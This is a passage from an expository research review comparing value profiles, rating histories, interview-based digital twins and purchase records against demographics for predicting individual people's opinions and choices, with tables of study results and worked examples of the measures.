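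The texts were also fairly general. Orlikowski and colleagues expect demographics to be more useful when a text concerns the rater's own group, citing research in which LGBTQ people tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than others did. Other descriptions of a person can still help with new raters, since written summaries of people's values do carry over to people outside the training data.

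## Value profiles: how much each description of a person tells a model

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model turn each person's past ratings into a short written description of their values, called a value profile. They then measured how much the profile helped a second model predict the person's other ratings.

### From ratings to a written profile

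The first model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and lists values or beliefs that might explain them. It is instructed to give general beliefs and is allowed to speculate. The profile of someone who rarely objects to rude chatbot conversations might include "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Focus on intent rather than impact". The second model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new item and gives a probability for each possible rating.

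The researchers trained only the decoder, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Training the encoder too might have improved predictions, but the profiles might have become a code that only the decoder could use.

The researchers trained on half of the people and tested on the other half, repeating this with five random splits. Demographics therefore could not help by identifying individual raters the model had already seen, as they had in the five-task study. For each test person, the encoder saw some ratings and the decoder predicted the rest. For comparison, the researchers also trained decoders with other inputs. One received no information about the person, one received the person's demographic attributes, and one received the past ratings directly.

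### Measuring usable information

Sorensen and colleagues compare these descriptions by their effect on test loss. For a single rating, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rating the person actually chose. It is 0 if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if p was 50%, and 4.6 if p was 1%. The usable information in a description D is the fall in average loss when the model receives it:

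I(D → Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, D)

Here X is the item, Y is the person's rating, and each H is the average loss of a model trained with the information listed after the bar. Losses are in nats because they are calculated with natural logarithms.

In the worked example from the first section, members of group A choose the short answer 60% of the time and members of group B 40%, while each person belongs to a type that makes the same choice 80% of the time. A model given only a person's group has an average loss of −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673. Without any information the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693, so the group reduces the loss by 0.020 nats.

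| What the model knows | Accuracy | Average loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| The group | 60% | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| One past choice | 68% | 0.627 | 0.066 |
| The person's type | 80% | 0.500 | 0.193 |

Small numbers of nats can therefore matter in practice. The measure also penalises stereotyping, unlike accuracy. If a model were 99% sure that each member of A would choose the short answer, and equally sure of the opposite for B, it would still be right 60% of the time. But its average loss would be 1.85 nats, far worse than if it knew nothing about them.

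The information is "usable" by a particular model, and a stronger decoder might learn more from the same description.

### Past ratings, profiles and demographics

The table shows usable information, in nats, for six datasets. It uses the profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of three encoders, and the largest number of past ratings tested for each dataset, which ranges from 8 to 32 per person.

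| Dataset | Demographics | Value profile | Profile and demographics | Past ratings | Share kept by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinions) | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | – | 0.286 | – | 0.305 | 94% |
| Habermas (UK opinions) | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.042 | 52% |
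| PRISM (chatbot replies) | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 220% |

The first four datasets have over 30,000 ratings each and give much more reliable results than the last two. In all four, past ratings contained the most usable information, and profiles kept over 70% of it. But the 94% for ValuePrism is weak evidence about people, because the "raters" in that dataset are individual values, rights and duties.

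Demographics barely helped predict ratings of hate speech and chatbot safety. A single past rating provided 0.016 nats of information for hate speech and 0.025 for chatbot safety, several times as much as all the demographic attributes together. Demographics left accuracy on chatbot safety at about 72%, while value profiles raised it to 75.7% and 16 past ratings raised it to 77.0%.

The hate speech figures also help explain a conflict in the previous section. They come from the toxicity dataset in which Fleisig and colleagues found a large benefit from demographics and survey answers. Sorensen and colleagues gave their decoder a similar list of 18 facts, including political affiliation and media habits, and gained only 0.003 nats. The models and rating scales differed, but the name-tag effect may also have inflated the gains Fleisig and colleagues found. The importance of religion alone provided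 0.010 nats, more than the full list, so the decoder evidently did not make the best use of a long list, and 0.003 probably understates what those facts can add.

### Why opinions are the exception

OpinionQA is the only dataset in which demographics provided more information than profiles, and the reason is ideology. The researchers also trained decoders on one attribute at a time, which makes it possible to compare each attribute with a number of earlier survey answers:

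| Information about the person | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Sex, education or income (each) | 0.002 |
| Race or marital status (each) | 0.004 |
| Religion | 0.022 |
| One earlier answer | 0.023 |
| Political party | 0.069 |
| Four earlier answers | 0.081 |
| Political ideology | 0.091 |
| Eight earlier answers | 0.117 |
| All 11 attributes | 0.128 |
| 32 earlier answers | 0.158 |

Someone's place on the scale from liberal to conservative gave the model more information than four of their earlier answers, while their sex or race gave it much less than one answer did. Without party and ideology, demographics would have looked much weaker here too. But political affiliation provided only 0.001 nats in the hate speech data.

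Profiles and demographics together did about as well as either alone, or better, with clear improvements in the two opinion datasets. In OpinionQA, the combination did as well as 32 earlier answers. Adding demographics to a profile made no real difference in the hate speech and chatbot-safety data. The researchers did not test demographics together with past ratings, so the gain in OpinionQA could mean that the profile left out political information that the answers contained.

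### The noisy PRISM result

For PRISM, the decoder predicted which of the two highest-rated opening replies a person had preferred. Unlike PersonalRewardBench, this tested a model trained to use demographic attributes. But the data included only about 8,000 choices from 1,400 people, so each person's history was very short. Accuracy was 56.6% with no information about the person, 58.6% with demographics, 58.0% with past choices and 60.4% with profiles. Most of these figures have a margin of error of around two points.

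The 220% in the table means profiles appeared to contain over twice as much usable information as the choices they came from. This is possible, because a summary may be easier for a model to use than raw examples, but noise is a more likely explanation. One of the most informative single "demographic" variables, at 0.013 nats, appears from its name to record only the order of items in the survey. The variables also included people's own instructions for an ideal AI system, which are stated preferences. PRISM therefore cannot establish how the three sources rank.

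### Grouping people by how they rate

A separate profile for each person may reveal more than that person would like. Sorensen and colleagues therefore also sorted people into a few groups with shared profiles:

1. Take 100 profiles at random as candidates.
2. Use the decoder to calculate how well each candidate predicts each training person's ratings.
3. Search for the two, four or eight profiles that give the lowest total loss when each person is assigned to the one that suits them best.
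4. Assign each new person to the profile that best predicts the ratings they have already given.

This method can group people by their ratings even if they rated different items, because the decoder can estimate how someone with a given profile would rate any item. Many other methods need people to have rated the same items. The table compares the groups, or clusters, with the most informative single attribute in each dataset.

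| Grouping | OpinionQA | Hate speech | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attribute | 0.091 (ideology) | 0.010 (importance of religion) | 0.002 (country) |
| Two clusters | 0.088 | −0.004 | 0.064 |
| Four clusters | 0.109 | 0.029 | 0.093 |
| Eight clusters | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| A profile for each person | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 |

Clusters beat the best single attribute in all three datasets, with no more groups than that attribute had. Two clusters were enough for chatbot safety, and four for opinions and hate speech. The comparison favours clusters in one respect, because the system needs some of a person's ratings before it can assign them to a cluster, so only the attribute is available for a new user with no history. All 11 attributes together provided slightly more information about opinions (0.128) than eight clusters did.

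In OpinionQA, the two clusters largely matched ideology, although the encoder had not seen anyone's demographic record. One consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, and the other mostly of liberals. In DICES, each of the four clusters contained a similar mix of genders, ages, ethnic groups, education levels and countries. The clusters differed mainly in how readily people judged a conversation to be harmful. A company that balanced its safety raters by demographics could therefore still end up with too many strict or lenient ones.

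Eight shared profiles predicted DICES ratings better than a separate profile for each person. This may be because the system chose each person's shared profile by checking its predictions against their ratings, whereas the encoder wrote individual profiles without that check. Encoder quality also mattered, as profiles from two smaller Gemma encoders made predictions on DICES worse than having no information about the rater (−0.015 and −0.038 nats). The test group was small, at half of the dataset's 160 raters.

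### Do people recognise themselves?

Sorensen and colleagues argue that people could read a value profile and correct it, which they cannot do with a list of numbers. They also argue that it is fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by circumstances they did not choose, such as their country of birth. But a profile is still a guess, because different values could explain the same ratings and the encoder may infer the wrong ones.

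The researchers tested readability with a language model instead of people. They gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings to match. For example, it had to decide whether someone who values individual liberty or someone who puts the collective good first would call refusing a vaccine immoral. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. The task was easier because the researchers had picked the profiles whose predictions differed most. The result shows that the decoder responds to the meaning of a profile, but not that the profile describes the person accurately.

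Later studies asked people about descriptions of themselves, though none used Sorensen and colleagues' profiles. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. Participants rated 77.2% of the inferences accurate. In some errors, the system mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user, as when it treated a detail in a pasted job description as true of the applicant.

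Conversations also give a partial view of a person. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot for about a month, and a language model then inferred their values. Its estimates agreed moderately with a standard values questionnaire, but it tended to overrate self-direction and underrate tradition. One participant who had talked mostly about work objected that "my job is just a certain part of my life".

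In the same study, a language model answered questions as each participant, and the participants rated how much the answers sounded like them. When the ratings are converted to a scale from 0% to 100%, answers based on chat history scored 77%, answers based on the questionnaire 73%, and answers based on a random persona 51%. With only 20 people, the four-point difference is too small to show that conversations are a better source than a questionnaire.

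### Do corrections improve predictions?

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), which profiled scientists from their published papers, one participant called their profile "a really good starting point to review and refine". *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested whether such refinement makes predictions more accurate. About 450 people made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and another 449 chose between films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what it implied, for instance that they liked emotional depth in films. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

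The table shows how many percentage points these corrections added to the accuracy of predictions, compared with the same method using choices alone.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the versions with and without corrections became about equally accurate. Asking people to correct a description may therefore be most useful for new users. The gains in the table depend on settings the researchers selected after the experiment. The more cautious settings used during the sessions gave smaller gains.

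In every case, participants preferred the summaries that included their corrections, even for films with the keep-or-remove option, where accuracy did not improve. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a similar finding for music, where how well people thought a profile represented them was only weakly related to how well it predicted their tastes. User approval is therefore a poor test of a profile's accuracy. People may still have good reason to want control over a description, even one that predicts their choices correctly, if it reflects habits they would like to change.

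Editing is useful only if the system acts on the edits. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender system, already in use, that lets people edit a written list of their interests and gives those edits lasting priority over its own inferences. In randomised tests, the interests people added affected what the system recommended.

### Asking people for their values directly

A system can avoid some false inferences by asking people about their values instead of guessing them from ratings. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used survey history, in the form of 152 Americans' answers to a 57-item questionnaire. They had Llama 3.1 8B give advice on dilemmas in which values conflict, then compared how important the relevant values were to each person with how strongly the advice expressed them.

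| Information in the prompt | Rank correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| None | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation | 0.133 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 |
| Only the values most relevant to the question | 0.372 |

Demographics made almost no difference, even when they included political affiliation. Selecting the relevant values from a profile worked better than providing the whole profile, just as selecting relevant earlier answers worked better than providing all of them in OpinionQA.

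The test favours value profiles, however, because it checks whether the advice reflects the values in the prompt, not whether people would prefer the advice. Another language model did the scoring, and human readers noticed a much smaller change. When the prompt named two values to emphasise, readers rated the presence of those values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale. The researchers also chose the 152 people to be as different from one another as possible, which probably makes personalisation look more useful than it would be for typical users.

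### Accurate profiles can still be unwelcome

People can object to profiling even when it is accurate. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 22 of the 215 inferences were inaccurate and made participants uncomfortable, and another 15 were accurate but still made them uncomfortable. The accurate ones tended to concern emotional difficulties, identity or unpublished work, and in such cases participants wanted to limit who could use the information. Participants' average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 with the AI company using an inference, 2.58 with advertisers and 2.34 with outside services that act on the user's behalf.

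In the study by Yun and colleagues, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies building value profiles. Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, so the same profile could help a company or campaign manipulate that person. They argue that systems should use value profiles only with consent that people can withdraw, and should tell users when they have tailored a reply to their values.

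Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people create their own profiles, for example through an interview, so that they can choose what to reveal. They also consider demographic data still useful, even where it predicts individual ratings poorly, because developers need it to check whether a system works worse for some groups than for others.

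## Digital twins: when a long personal history adds little

In most comparisons so far, a few relevant answers or ratings predicted a person better than demographics did. A digital twin is built from far more data, such as several hundred survey answers or a long interview transcript, so its advantage over demographics should be larger. Two big US projects have tested this, and their conclusions seem incompatible.

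### Twins from two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 participants with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each person talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed a script from the American Voices Project and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered people's life stories, experiences such as arrests in the family, and views on current issues. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

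Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money, for example deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered the same questions as each participant. It received the person's demographic profile, their interview, their survey answers, or the last two together. The demographic profile included political leanings, as is common in this research. Its input never included the answer it had to predict, and the researchers dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table compares these digital twins with a system that makes the same prediction for everyone.

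| Measure | Same for everyone | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Interview and survey | Participants after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers correct | 59.3% | 60.4% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Average error, personality (1–5 scale) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Average error, economic games (0–1 scale) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

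Individual information clearly helped predict survey answers and personality, while demographics did little or no better than treating everyone alike. None of the information helped predict behaviour in the economic games. The small differences between the five kinds of twin tested, including one that used a short self-description, were not significant.

The first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, reported a normalised accuracy (accuracy divided by self-consistency) of 85% for interview twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a later version with 83% for interviews and 74% for demographics. The newest figures work out at 87% for interviews and 76% for demographics.

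On this measure, always giving the most common answer would score 75%. Interview twins close half the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency.

Most of the benefit didn't require the whole interview. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the model was mainly using what people said rather than how they said it.

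### The Twin-2K-500 mega-study

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset made up mostly of survey answers rather than records of everyday behaviour. More than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions, which took about 145 minutes per person. More than half of the questions come from personality tests. The rest cover thinking skills, economic preferences, classic experiments on biases in judgement, whether the person would buy each of 40 products, and demographics.

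In an earlier test, twins built from these data had a normalised accuracy of 88%, but the test did not compare them with predictions based on demographics. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects including hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 took part. They preregistered 164 outcomes, publishing the list before collecting the data. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant.

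To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the largest gap possible on the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833.

| Information | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
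| Language model, no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic variables, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full history | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Moving from demographics to the full history produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy (p = 0.37), but it raised the correlation by more than a third. The model with no personal data had a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of the same question, and the model could respond to those differences.

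### How the same data show no gain and a clear gain

Converting the correlations to errors shows that the two results are consistent. If predictions have a correlation of r with people's answers, the best linear adjustment of those predictions has a typical error √(1 − r²) times the error from predicting the average for everyone. This factor is √(1 − 0.145²) = 0.989 for demographics and √(1 − 0.197²) = 0.980 for the full history, so using the full history instead of demographics should reduce the error by only about 1%.

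That is close to what happened. The average error (1 minus the accuracy) fell from 0.254 to 0.252, or by 0.8%. The match is only approximate because the formula uses squared errors and the study used absolute ones. Still, a rise in correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 and a nearly flat accuracy score can reflect the same modest improvement.

The accuracy scale can also make a real improvement look trivial. On the question about lacking control, the full history raised the correlation about fivefold and cut the average error by 14%, from 0.108 to 0.093. The formula would predict a cut of about 16%. Peng and colleagues nonetheless describe accuracy as "virtually unchanged".

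Suppose a company wants to contact the half of its customers who are keenest on a product, and that both the predictions and the customers' real interest follow a bell curve. If it picks people at random, 50% of them will be in the keener half. With an overall correlation of 0.145, 54.6% will be, and using the full history, which raises the correlation to 0.197, increases this to 56.3%. Few companies would notice a gain of 1.7 percentage points.

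### How much twins rely on group traits

Peng and colleagues also looked at whether the full-history twins behaved like individuals. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the twins' answers and three other sets of answers:

- 0.252 from the answers of the real people
- 0.175 from the answers of a model with no personal data
- 0.132 from the answers of twins with demographics only

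The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers conclude that the twins differed too little from the underlying model, and that when they did differ, they relied on demographic stereotypes instead of the rest of the history.

These distances are weaker evidence than they look, because even an ideal twin might produce a similar pattern. When a person's history contains little about the question, the best guess is close to the typical answer. The spread of the best linear predictions equals the spread of the real answers multiplied by the correlation between the two, so at a correlation of 0.197 it should be about a fifth as large. Real answers also reflect momentary whims that no history can predict, which increases their distance from any twin. The full-history twins shared a language model and 14 facts with the demographic twins, so some similarity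 between them was inevitable.

Even when the method is reasonable for predicting one person, the twins' low variation can make it misleading for simulating a population. A pollster needs the unusual answers as well as the typical ones, and twins that all give sensible guesses will leave out the unusual ones.

When Park and colleagues ran similar tests on 200 of their participants, demographic twins again looked generic. Their survey answers matched those of a model with no personal data 75% of the time, and those of the real person only 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and survey answers were closer to the person, matching 73% of the person's answers and 64% of the generic model's. They also matched the person 3.6 percentage points more often than they matched a prediction based on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Twins built from only a short self-description matched the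 demographic prediction 15.6 points more often than they matched the person.

So a twin built from a long history isn't always generic. Some caution is reasonable because three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it. The researchers share participants' survey answers with other academics but not the interviews, which makes the interview results harder to check than those from Twin-2K-500.

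*From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, by Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), also found that twins built from demographics were more alike within age and gender groups than twins built from survey answers. The researchers simulated Americans answering questions about retirement saving, using either seven demographic attributes, not including ideology, or an average of 465 survey answers per person. Differences between age and gender groups accounted for 17% of the variation in reported saving among the demographic twins and 6% among the survey-based twins. The researchers had no individual human answers for comparison, so they could not tell which twins were closer to real people.

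### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The two projects also gave their twins different tasks. The survey twins in the interview project could see a person's answers to other questions in the same survey. The interviews also stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten, even after overlapping questions were removed. The twins in the mega-study had to answer new questions about hiring algorithms and luxury goods from a history made up largely of personality tests.

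The economic games are the clearest evidence that this matters. The survey and the games involved the same people, the same language model and most of the same personal information, but the history that raised accuracy on the survey by 12 points did not improve accuracy on the games. Participants played fairly consistently, so their choices were predictable in principle. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

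A model trained on other participants' game choices did little better with the interviews and survey answers (an average error of 0.24) than with demographics (0.25). The histories may contain little about how people play, or the model may have failed to use the relevant information, since it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

Twins did much better when the history and the test came from the same survey. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running study of households, to build twins of 500 people and test them on 183 held-out questions. The twins' best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation was 0.590. The accuracy is only four percentage points higher than in the mega-study, which used the same measure, but the correlation is three times as high. If the company in the earlier example ranked its customers with a correlation of 0.590, 70% of the people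 it chose would be in the right half.

Garzón and colleagues found a similar advantage among people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. They gave Qwen 3, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters, either seven demographic attributes or about 175 answers from a European survey on ageing, including those seven. They withheld only the question they were testing, so closely related ones stayed in the history. The twins given the full set of answers did better on 14 of 15 questions and equally well on the other. The table shows results for some of these questions, along with those of a random forest, a conventional statistical method that the researchers trained on other people's answers to the same question.

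| Question | Score | Demographics | Survey answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | Correlation | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Chance of living to a given age | Correlation | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Satisfaction with life | Correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Own health | F1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Need for help with medical instructions | F1 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
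| Willingness to take financial risks | F1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Change in memory since the last interview | F1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by using one kind of questionnaire to predict another. They used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. Each twin's history came from one-off surveys before 2023, and the test questions came from the panel's regular 2023 questionnaires on subjects such as health, work, politics and personality. The 34 background variables cover facts such as age, household composition and income, but not ideology. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 twins of 500 people. A lower distance means the twins' answers to each question were distributed more like the real ones.

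| Information about the person | Answers matched exactly | Distance from real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background variables | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| Background, summary and the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Background variables raised the share of exact matches by 2.9 percentage points, and years of survey history added another 2.4. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, gained about as much from the history. The gain from history is well below the gains from survey answers in the interview project, but larger than the near-zero accuracy gain in the mega-study.

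Comparisons between projects can't settle this, because the projects also differ in their models, countries and scoring. But a pattern within the mega-study suggests the same conclusion. The twins' correlations were higher on outcomes related to cognitive skills, which the history covered with 85 questions, and lower on political outcomes, for which it included little beyond party and ideology.

### Irrelevant answers in a long history

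A long history may also bury the useful answers. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tested this on the part of Twin-2K-500 in which people say whether they would buy a product at a given price. They used the answers of 20 people about 20 products to work out which parts of a history mattered. The procedure had three steps:

1. A language model read the purchase questions and proposed six traits that might affect the decisions.
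2. For each trait, the system searched the person's history for evidence and checked whether adding this evidence improved predictions. Two traits passed: restraint in spending, and liking for distinctive brands.
3. The system compared rules for combining the two traits. It chose one that applies each trait separately, and only to products for which it is relevant.

The resulting profile used just seven of the person's earlier answers. The researchers tested it on 30 new people and 20 new products. Participants had answered the purchase questions in two survey rounds, so each prediction could be scored against both. With the full history, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, correctly predicted 57.3% of answers in one round and 55.8% in the other, compared with 62.3% and 62.6% with the seven answers and the rule. People gave the same answer in both rounds 85.0% of the time.

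Seven relevant answers therefore worked better than several hundred mixed ones. But part of the five-to-seven-point advantage may come from the rule, which the system had learned from other people's purchase decisions. The full-history twin had no such training. The experiment shows how to use a history better, but it had no demographic twin, so it doesn't measure how far history beats demographics.

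A follow-up by the same team suggests that reorganising the history in a general way helps less. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a language model sort each history into three sections: the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. Across 100 people and 17 tasks, accuracy was 1.27 points higher than with the full transcript for one small model and 1.19 points higher for another. Most of the gain came from the section on what people value, which included their budgets and attitudes to risk. Letting the model draw bolder inferences from the answers had no detectable benefit.

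Even these gains come largely from the purchase questions, which made up a third of the scored items. When the researchers gave all 17 tasks equal weight, the improvement remained significant with only one of the two models.

Clutter is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak results in the mega-study. Peng and colleagues replaced the full history of about 128,000 characters with a summary a tenth as long, and the twins did about equally well. However, each person's summary was the same for every question, so it could have left out details that mattered for a particular one. In the German study, accuracy and correlation both kept rising as the model received more answers, though the last quarter of the questions added little. All three models in that study also did better with the raw answers than with a written summary, whereas Ye and colleagues found the opposite.

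### Information that models fail to use

The histories may contain useful information that language models fail to extract. On the European ageing survey, the random forest beat the twins given survey answers on 11 of 15 questions. For the question about the chance of working after 63, its correlation was 0.44, against 0.28 for the twins. The random forest had the advantage of seeing other people's answers to the same question, but its predictions show that the histories held useful information.

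Training helped less in the interview project. A conventional statistical model trained on demographics and survey answers predicted 72.6% of answers correctly. Claude Opus 5.5, given interviews and survey answers but no special training, predicted 72.8%, and the best fine-tuned language model reached 75.2%. Even without special training, a strong model was evidently using most of the information that these methods could find.

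Weak models were probably not the main problem in the mega-study, because stronger ones did not solve it. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, but the highest correlation from any setting was 0.232, which came from the original GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned down. Deng and colleagues gave the full purchase-task history to three other models, including the larger GPT-5.4, and none did reliably better than GPT-5.4 nano in both survey rounds.

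Language models can also have the opposite problem of answering questions more accurately than the people they simulate. Garzón and colleagues asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. Nearly all the demographic twins gave the correct answer, €2,420, while many real people made mistakes or said they didn't know. Adding survey answers led the twins to make slightly more mistakes, but they still failed to reproduce most of the human errors. More personal history may do little to fix this, because the model has to answer without using information that the person lacks.

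### Realistic totals and unrealistic people

Personal history often improves the overall distribution of answers more than it improves individual predictions. In the Dutch study, it raised exact matches by only 2.4 points over background variables, but it reduced the distance between the twins' answers and the real distribution by 18%. Background variables had already reduced that distance by 29%, so demographics contributed more to this improvement than personal history did.

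On the European ageing survey, history made a larger difference. Garzón and colleagues measured the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the twins' distribution to match the real one. This share averaged 42% for twins built from demographics and 28% for twins built from survey answers. Twins look better when judged by these distributions than when checked person by person.

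But a simulated population can have the right percentages for each question and still consist of implausible people. Suppose 30% of a country attends church weekly and 30% does not believe in God. A simulation could reproduce both figures while making many of the churchgoers atheists.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, test how closely simulated people match real individuals. They represent each person by their answers to 100 questions. For every real person, they measure the distance between that person's answers and those of the most similar simulated person, then do the same with the most similar other real person. To focus on people who are hard to match, they take the distance that 95% of people fall within for each comparison, and divide the simulated figure by the real one. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated people match real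 people as well as another sample of real people would.

The study compared six language models with two simple programs fitted to the real answers. The models received up to eight attributes of each simulated person, which could include party and ideology for the US election survey.

| Method | World Values Survey (US) | US election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
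| Random answers in the right proportions | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Random answers that also keep the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The language models did worse than a program that picked each answer independently of the others. With stronger models or more reasoning, some matched that program, but none matched a second one. Both programs had an unfair advantage because they had access to the real percentages.

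The twins in the Dutch study had a related problem, although they drew on real people's histories and these simulated people did not. Jia and colleagues grouped the real participants by similar answers, did the same with their twins, and compared the two groupings on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 scored 0.000, whether or not the twins were given any history, and the highest score for any model was 0.133.

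## Recommender systems: purchases and viewing against age and gender

Most digital twins rely on what people said about themselves rather than what they did. Shops and streaming services record what people buy and watch, sometimes for years. In the 1990s, marketing researchers used such records to work out how much a customer's history is worth compared with their demographics.

### How collaborative filtering works

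Recommender systems choose which products, films or songs to show each person. Many use collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns across users' ratings or choices. In an example from Scientific American, two people who liked the Sherlock Holmes series equally may share other tastes.

A common version predicts a rating by adding four parts:

predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i + p_u · q_i

- μ is the average of all ratings.
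- b_u is the user's offset, which is negative for harsh raters and positive for generous ones.
- b_i is the item's offset, which is positive for films that most people like.
- p_u · q_i is the match between the user's factors and the item's factors. The system multiplies each of the user's factors by the corresponding item factor and adds the results.

Suppose the average rating on a film website is 3.5 stars. Ana tends to rate films 0.2 stars below average, and a thriller gets 0.3 stars more than average. Ana's factors are 0.8 and −0.5, and the thriller's are 1.0 and 0.4. Their match is 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, so her predicted rating is 3.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 4.2 stars. Ben tends to rate films at the average, and his factors are −0.6 and 0.9. His match with the thriller is −0.24, so his predicted rating is 3.5 + 0.3 − 0.24 = 3.56 stars.

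Only the match reflects personal taste. Without it, the formula would be a pooled model that ranked films in the same order for everyone, because a user's offset raises or lowers all their predictions equally.

The system learns the factors by adjusting them until its predictions fit the known ratings. This works because many people rate the same films. The system can work out a film's factors from other people's ratings, and then work out Ana's factors from her ratings of several such films.

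Demographics can help when Ana hasn't rated anything yet. *Regression-based Latent Factor Models* (Agarwal and Chen, 2009) uses regression to predict a user's factors from known characteristics. If people of Ana's age and gender have average factors of 0.2 and 0.1, the system can start with those. Her match with the thriller would be 0.24 and her predicted rating 4.04, assuming an offset of zero. As she rates films, the system's estimates of her factors move from the group's averages towards her own values of 0.8 and −0.5.

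### What a purchase history is worth

A coupon loses money if it goes to someone who would have paid full price. Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, used this problem to put a monetary value on different kinds of information about a household. Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, explain the general method:

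1. Use the available information to estimate how each household responds to prices, including how uncertain the estimate is.
2. Choose the offer with the highest expected profit for each household.
3. Repeat this with different information. The difference in total profit is the value of the extra information.

In the 1996 study, targeting coupons using a fairly short purchase history brought in 2.5 times as much extra revenue as giving everyone the same coupon. Using data from just one purchase occasion brought in 1.5 times as much as the blanket coupon, while demographics had limited value.

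These gains depend on the statistical model being right, because the same model chose the coupons and estimated how much they would earn. *Optimal Price Targeting* (Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal, 2021) avoided this problem by checking targeting decisions against real purchases. It used 22 months of data on households that bought groceries at two supermarket chains. It used the first 15 months for training and the last seven to test decisions about whether to offer each household Hellmann's mayonnaise at $3.00 instead of $4.79.

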